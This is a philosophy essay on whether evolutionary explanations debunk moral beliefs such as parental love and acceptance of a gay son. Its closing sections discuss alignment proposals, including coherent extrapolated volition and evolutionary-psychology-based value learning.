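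*Evolution, Utilitarianism, and Normative Uncertainty* (2022) offers a different defence, arguing that a rational person takes account of uncertainty about what matters. Suppose a nurse has read the debunkers and now thinks there is only a 10% chance that suffering is bad and a 90% chance that nothing matters. She should still give a patient a painkiller, because she does some good if suffering is bad and loses nothing if nothing matters.

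This is a good reason to go on relieving pain, but it also brings back some favouritism. Suppose a mother thinks there is a 90% chance that all children count equally and a 10% chance that her own child should count ten times as much to her as a stranger's. If she can compare the two views on one scale, she should give her own child 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 times the weight of a stranger's. Debunking can therefore reduce her partiality without removing it.

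Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, doubts that de Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument in their paper of the same title treats egoism and favouritism fairly. Selection should have produced a mixture of concern for oneself and for one's relatives, so it explains pure egoism no better than it explains pure impartiality. Sidgwick claimed it was "certainly not" self-evident that parents have stronger duties to their own children than to anyone else they could help just as much. Crisp strongly suspects that the vast majority of rational people would disagree. If utilitarians can appeal to what seems self-evident on reflection, so can parents who favour their own children.

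Crisp has nevertheless become more sympathetic to debunking self-interest. He imagines one planet whose inhabitants would sacrifice something valuable for no reason, and another whose inhabitants readily sacrifice their own good for others and don't think it matters who benefits. The people on the first planet seem less rational to him. But because philosophers who are equally well placed to judge still disagree, he thinks they should suspend judgement about who is right.

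De Lazari-Radek and Singer are right that selection explains some moral beliefs much better than others, but they can't use this to discredit a parent's special concern for her child without also undermining the rest of utilitarianism. At most, they give her a reason to be less confident that the concern reflects an independent duty.

### A mother's love and her beliefs

A mother's love for her gay son has a clear evolutionary explanation, since parents who loved their children looked after them better. But love isn't a belief, so learning this explanation can't show that her love is unjustified in the way a belief can be. She may also believe that she owes her son more than she owes the boy next door. This belief, one of Street's examples, is easier to undermine, because selection would have encouraged it whether or not there was an independent truth for it to match. If she came to doubt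 it, she might give more to other people's children, but she would have no reason to care less about her son.

Suppose she also believes it is wrong to treat a child worse for being gay. This belief became common within a single lifetime, far too quickly for natural selection to explain. A debunker therefore has much weaker grounds for claiming that evolution produced this belief than for claiming that it produced the belief in special duties to one's own children.

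The belief isn't completely safe from debunking, because it partly depends on the belief that her son's happiness matters. Kahane imagines a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. Someone tells him that his backyard is nothing special and that he should count all the grass in the world. But if counting grass is pointless, counting it impartially is pointless too. Similarly, if a debunker could show that we have no reason to think any child's happiness matters, extending concern to gay children as well as straight ones would not give us one.

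An argument that powerful would equally discredit the belief that it is good to have descendants, so it wouldn't help a sceptic who thinks that parents should care about reproduction instead.

Processes other than selection can also fail to track the truth. If the mother changed her mind about gay people only because her friends did, and would have changed it back if they had, she is relying on them as the traveller relied on the local, and her belief is only as well supported as theirs. But suppose she used to think that gay men were dangerous to children and could never be happy, and gave this up after getting to know several of them. Then she was responding to evidence, because she would probably have kept her old beliefs if the men had turned out to be dangerous and miserable. The evidence can't show that happiness matters or that harming children is wrong, but few people who reject gay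 children deny either.

Her husband might say that she accepts their son only because of what she has seen on television, and she might reply that he rejects their son only because of what he heard in church. Both explanations could be right, since both sides of a dispute can be open to debunking. If so, neither parent has shown that the other's view of their son is wrong, and they still have to discuss whether his being gay harms anyone.

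## What could give human values authority

Two parents who trace each other's views to television and to church still have to decide how to treat their son. Each wants the other to give way, and for that each needs to appeal to a value with some authority. A value has authority when it gives the person who holds it a reason to act, or gives other people a reason to defer to it. One kind of reason can exist without the other. A woman who wants to finish a jigsaw has a reason to keep looking for the last piece, but her husband has little reason to cancel dinner so that she can. Authority also differs from strength of desire. A man who is giving up smoking may want a cigarette more than anything else and still think the craving gives him no good reason to light one.

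According to one version of the authority claim, only reproduction has authority, because selection shaped everything else people want to serve reproduction. Philosophers have several accounts of where authority comes from, and only one could support that claim.

### Endorsing a value on reflection

Korsgaard argued in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that people, unlike other animals, can step back from an impulse and ask whether it is a reason to act. A desire becomes a reason if the person can endorse it on reflection. People decide this partly by considering how they see themselves, for example as a mother, a doctor or a friend. A mother who wonders whether to miss her son's wedding may find that she couldn't do it and still think of herself as his mother. Korsgaard also argued that anyone who values things in this way must value their own humanity, by which she meant the capacity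 to act for reasons, and therefore everyone else's.

Christine Korsgaard considered an evolutionary account of morality. Suppose a biologist proved that right acts are those that preserve the species, and that selection has given people powerful instincts to perform them. This would explain why people act morally. But a woman who felt a powerful instinct to die for the species could still ask why the species should matter more than the people in it, and the biologist's proof wouldn't contain an answer.

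The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected with the example of a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. He has reflected on the code and endorses it wholeheartedly, though it requires him to do hideous things. Korsgaard replied that his obligation to the code is real in a sense, but that further reflection would lead him to give up the role. Her reply depends on the claim that he must value everyone's humanity, but he might value his own capacity to act for reasons without thinking this commits him to valuing that capacity in his victims.

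### Following from a person's other attitudes

Street uses her dilemma about selection and independent moral truths to argue for constructivism. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) describes constructivism as the view that moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would construct from people's actual moral attitudes. In Street's version, a value has authority for a person if it follows from that person's other values, given the facts. Suppose a father thinks it's acceptable to disown his gay son, but also thinks that nobody should suffer for something they can't help, and knows that his son can't help being gay. His own attitudes give him a reason to change his mind.

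Dale and Saad compare morality on this view to etiquette. Our attitudes settle which fork is correct to use, so we don't worry that evolution has given us false beliefs about it. Likewise, on this view, if people had evolved to have different attitudes, the moral facts would have been different too.

The obvious objection is that someone's attitudes can be perfectly consistent and still appalling. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a Caligula who wants above all to make others suffer and makes no mistakes of fact or logic. Street accepts that this man would have reason to torture people. She can add that everyone else has reason to stop him, so his values would have authority for him but not for us. Her position is coherent, but most people think Caligula is still getting something wrong.

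Constructivism doesn't entirely protect moral beliefs from evolutionary explanations either. Dale and Saad imagine someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong but would give up that belief after reflecting on how it evolved. A constructivist would have to count those evolutionary facts as evidence against the belief.

### Matching an independent truth

Realists hold that a value has authority when it matches a truth that is independent of what people value. On this view, Caligula is mistaken about cruelty, just as someone can be mistaken about which mushrooms are safe. But Street's dilemma makes it hard to explain how people would have come to know such truths.

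Moral realists also have to explain why a moral fact should matter to someone whose values oppose it. Suppose an oracle that had never been wrong told a mother that she ought to disown her son for being gay, and that there was no further reason. She might well ask why she should care. A realist could answer that the announcement would be evidence that the oracle had made its first mistake. That answer is sensible, but it relies on the values the mother already has. If those values can overrule the oracle, they seem to hold most of the authority.

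### Serving a biological function

The remaining account makes fitness the standard, and Felis develops a version of it in his 2009 doctoral dissertation, *Evolved Value and the Foundations of Ethical Theory*. He argues that Aristotle, Kant and Mill all started from something they took to be, as a matter of fact, intrinsically valuable to every human being. He thinks that, from an evolutionary perspective, what is valuable to an organism is what benefits its fitness. Selection for helping relatives and returning favours extends this value to some others, and in people cultural selection extends it to everyone, at least in a certain respect.

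Functions set standards of a kind, but failing to meet them doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to act. A landmine that doesn't explode is a bad landmine, just as a heart that doesn't pump is a bad heart, yet this gives nobody a reason to repair the landmine. Similarly, someone who has no children may have failed at something bodies are "for" in this sense, without having any reason to do otherwise.

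David Hume identified the general problem in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He complained that writers on morality describe how things are and then suddenly begin to say how they ought to be, without explaining how the second follows from the first. The sceptic's argument has the same gap:

1. Selection shaped people's motives through their effects on reproduction.
2. So people ought to have as many descendants as they can.

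The conclusion follows only if we add the premise that people ought to pursue whatever effect led selection to favour their motives. That premise is a claim about what people ought to do, and no study of genes or fossils could confirm it.

Felis points out that monkeys and dogs react badly to unfair treatment, and that selection probably gave people their belief that fairness is good, but that neither fact shows that fairness *is* good. Researchers chose to study fairness because they already valued it. He thinks we can close the gap between such facts and what is good by finding out what is of intrinsic value to people. But "of value to" is ambiguous. If it means "good for the fitness of", the claim is biological and doesn't establish what anyone should do. If it means "worth pursuing for", he still needs to show that something has this kind of value.

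Hume's point applies equally to moving directly from "she loves her son" to "she ought to help him". Korsgaard and Street are in a better position because they start with a person who already takes some things to be reasons and ask what else that person is committed to.

G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903) includes a test for whether two terms mean the same thing. If we know that a man is unmarried, we can't sensibly ask whether he is a bachelor, but if we know that an act would give a woman more descendants, we can still ask whether it would be good. By this test, "good" doesn't mean "producing more descendants".

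Moore's test doesn't prove that goodness and fitness are different things. In 1700 a person could sensibly have asked whether water was H₂O, even though it was. Goodness may also turn out to be fitness, although the words differ in meaning. But chemists had evidence, because the composition of water explained what people already knew about it. Equating goodness with fitness would similarly have to match what we already believe about goodness, and in some cases it matches very badly.

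Suppose a man marries a widow who has a two-year-old son. A biologist he trusts tells him that if the boy died, the widow would have one more child with him, and that he could cause the boy's death through neglect that would look like illness. The boy isn't related to him, so the death would not reduce the man's inclusive fitness, while the extra child would increase it. If fitness alone sets the standard, the man ought to let the boy die.

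A defender could say that such men usually get caught. But this one wouldn't, and killing a child is wrong whether or not the killer is caught. Felis could say that cultural selection has made the boy's life valuable to the man. But then the standard is no longer the number of the man's descendants, and cultural selection has spread cruel customs as well as kind ones. A bolder defender might accept the conclusion and dismiss our horror at it as an evolved feeling, but the wish for descendants evolved too.

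None of this takes away the authority of the wish for children. On both Korsgaard's account and Street's, a couple who still want a child after thinking it over have a reason to try for one. Their wish gets its authority from its place among the things they care about, as a wish to learn the piano might.

### Learning where a value came from

A man who grew up poor is now rich but still works every weekend. He eventually realises that he has only ever wanted money to be safe. When he had no savings, a year of weekend work might have raised his chance of never being poor again from 60% to 75%. Now it raises that chance from 99% to 99.1%. If safety is worth 1 and poverty 0, as in Yudkowsky's model, the extra work was worth 0.15 then and is worth 0.001 now, so he should probably spend his weekends on something else.

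A mother who learns that selection favoured parental love has discovered only why her ancestors left more descendants than their neighbours. This doesn't give her the kind of reason to stop loving her child that the rich man had to stop pursuing money once he discovered what he wanted it for.

The man's childhood was a clue that led him to notice what he wanted the money for, but it isn't his reason to stop working. If he had found that he simply loved his job, the same childhood would have given him no reason to stop.

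An evolutionary origin can be a clue in the same way. Suppose the mother reads that selection may have favoured parents who gave more to their healthier children, and realises that she has been short with her sickly daughter for years. She may well decide to change, because she believes that her children deserve equal care. The theory helped her notice her behaviour, but she judged it by her own values. If fitness set the standard, she would have to ask instead whether she had been giving her daughter too much.

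### Goetz on machines that serve human values

Someone who wants to build a powerful AI to serve human values may need a nearly complete list of those values, which people rarely need otherwise. Dale and Saad divide this "alignment problem" into the technical problem of how to make a system act on the values its designers intend and the normative problem of which values those should be. Many technical proposals assume that the system should act on human preferences. Dale and Saad point out that some humans are sadists, and that humanity's moral record gives little reason to think its preferences are safe.

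Goetz concluded from his feedback argument that the project of giving machines human values was confused, not that machines should maximise the number of human descendants. The project's supporters wanted to keep people's values and remove their errors, and he didn't think anyone could tell the two apart.

One of Goetz's examples is a story about a psychology professor who paced as he lectured. His students agreed to look interested when he moved to the left and bored when he moved to the right. By the end of term he was giving the whole lecture from the front left corner without realizing it. Goetz asks whether the professor had a bias towards the corner or a preference for attentive students, and thinks there is no right answer. People are also inconsistent about such cases. They treat sex with contraception as satisfying a real desire but may call a taste for sugar a mistake, although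 both desires have lost their original function.

A reader replied that the taste for sugar is a real preference, not a mistake. The wish to stay healthy can outweigh it, and a diet drink can satisfy both. This explains many of Goetz's cases, and false beliefs explain others. Someone who eats a poisonous mushroom thinking it safe, for example, would agree that this was an error. The professor is harder to classify because he had no false belief about the corner, but we could tell him what had happened and see whether he still wanted to stand there.

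Goetz's second objection is that values conflict, and that they change so much that none can serve as a foundation. Modern people consider non-violence fundamental, but Homer's heroes admired skill at killing. One reply was that people with different values negotiate. Families and countries manage their differences this way, but a designer would still have to decide who negotiates and what happens when negotiation fails.

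Goetz argues that basic drives have no claim to priority, even if a designer might hope to find more agreement among them. He sees no reason why a bodily reaction such as sweating should overrule a considered judgement, and a list of drives that people share with dogs and pigs would omit most of what is distinctively human. He is right, but this also counts against his own view that reproduction is the only terminal value, because being more basic wouldn't give reproduction priority over love either.

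Finally, he doubts that human values would carry over to other bodies. A liking for salty food means nothing to a creature without a tongue, so a machine that enforced it would have to preserve the human body forever. A reader answered that the machine should want people to have the tastes they enjoy, which doesn't require it to like salt or make anyone else like it. Many values also aren't tied to a particular body. A mother could care whether her son was happy even if neither had a tongue.

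These objections rest on a dilemma. Goetz argues that if there are truths about value that don't depend on people, a machine should follow those instead of human values, and that if there aren't, human values have no definite meaning outside human bodies and surroundings. But even if independent truths exist, designers who can't identify them may have no better guide than human judgement. If none exist, human values could still settle many questions about human beings, who will presumably be the ones asking the machine for help.

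### What people would want if they knew more

Goetz was criticising a plan that Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The LessWrong Wiki's article of the same name explains the basic idea with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and chooses box A, but you know the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would respect his decision without helping him. To help, you have to work out what he would choose if he knew what you know.

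Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes Yudkowsky's proposal for an extremely advanced AI. The AI would predict what existing people would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments as fast as it could, and had better self-knowledge and self-control. It would then act to the extent that most of them would want the same things. For example, nearly everyone would presumably want not to be turned into paperclips.

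Like Korsgaard's and Street's accounts, this proposal bases the authority of values on what people would accept after reflection. It gives weight to descendants only as far as people would still want them. It also answers part of Goetz's objection about conflict, because the AI would not act on wants that people would never come to share.

But the answer depends on how the AI carries out the extrapolation. A devout father and his gay son may disagree sharply about what better self-control would be, and people who hear the same arguments in a different order may reach different conclusions. The extrapolated people would also have heard the debunking arguments, so the AI would have to predict how they would respond to Street's. Dale and Saad warn that an AI could draw its own conclusions from such arguments. A system that had learned to reject prejudice because of its tribal origins might also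 reject the importance of friends and family for the same reason. Dale and Saad prefer a "parliamentary" approach. A moral parliament generally lets rival moral views bargain like political parties, so that no single argument decides everything.

Yudkowsky expected to improve on his 2004 text after about a month. He later added that it had taken two days, though he thought the text was still close to correct.

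### Grounding the values in evolutionary psychology

Sotala says in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that there is no satisfactory definition of human values for an AI to learn. He proposes defining them as mental representations that encode the brain's value function, roughly its estimate of how rewarding different situations will be.

A more recent proposal on LessWrong, *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, defines human values as the preferences that people evolved to have, including a liking for flowers and temperatures of around 75°F as well as a sense of fairness. The AI would aim to satisfy these preferences rather than to increase fitness, so it would not try to maximise anyone's number of descendants.

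Under the proposal, evolved preferences rank only some outcomes. Suppose nearly everyone prefers both a free society and a close-knit one to human extinction, but people disagree about which society is better. A utility function could score the free society, the close-knit society and extinction at 3, 2 and 0, or at 2, 3 and 0. Both fit the preferences people share, so designers would still have to choose between them. Where evolved preferences have become harmful, as the love of sugar has, the proposal relies instead on what people would want if they knew more. One critic therefore saw it as a continuation of Yudkowsky's idea rather than an alternative, and the proposal's author partly agreed.

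Another critic objected that evolved values include ambition, a desire to dominate and loyalty to one's own tribe, none of which anyone should want in a powerful machine. The author answered that the AI should learn only the values that people share, and that it should care about human survival, not its own. But deciding which evolved preferences to leave out requires a standard that evolutionary psychology doesn't supply. How people acquire their values is also disputed. *Could you clarify what you mean*, a comment in another discussion, argues that people mostly learn them through fairly simple processes instead of inheriting them as detailed adaptations. If so, a study of what selection favoured would miss much of what people care about.

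The sharpest exchange was about whether an AI should be given moral weight. The proposal's author argued that people evolved to give moral weight to other evolved creatures, and that extending it to a machine they built is a "category error", which could be fatal if the machine were powerful and didn't share human goals. A reader replied that the suffering of any sentient being matters, regardless of evolution. The author said he was making no moral claim, only predicting that everyone might die and leaving readers to add that this would be bad, as almost all of them would. That prediction is a reason to be careful about which machines to build and how much power to give them, but it doesn't show that a machine's suffering wouldn't matter.

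The values humans share would do little to settle a disagreement between parents about their gay son. An AI that followed those values would know that parents generally love their children, but opinions about homosexuality have varied too much to be among them. The author suggests that if people who grow up in danger have evolved to put more weight on social cohesion, the definition of human values should include that too. A father who grew up in danger and wants his son to marry a woman for the family's sake might then be expressing a human value as genuine as his wife's acceptance, and the AI would still need another way to decide which parent to help.
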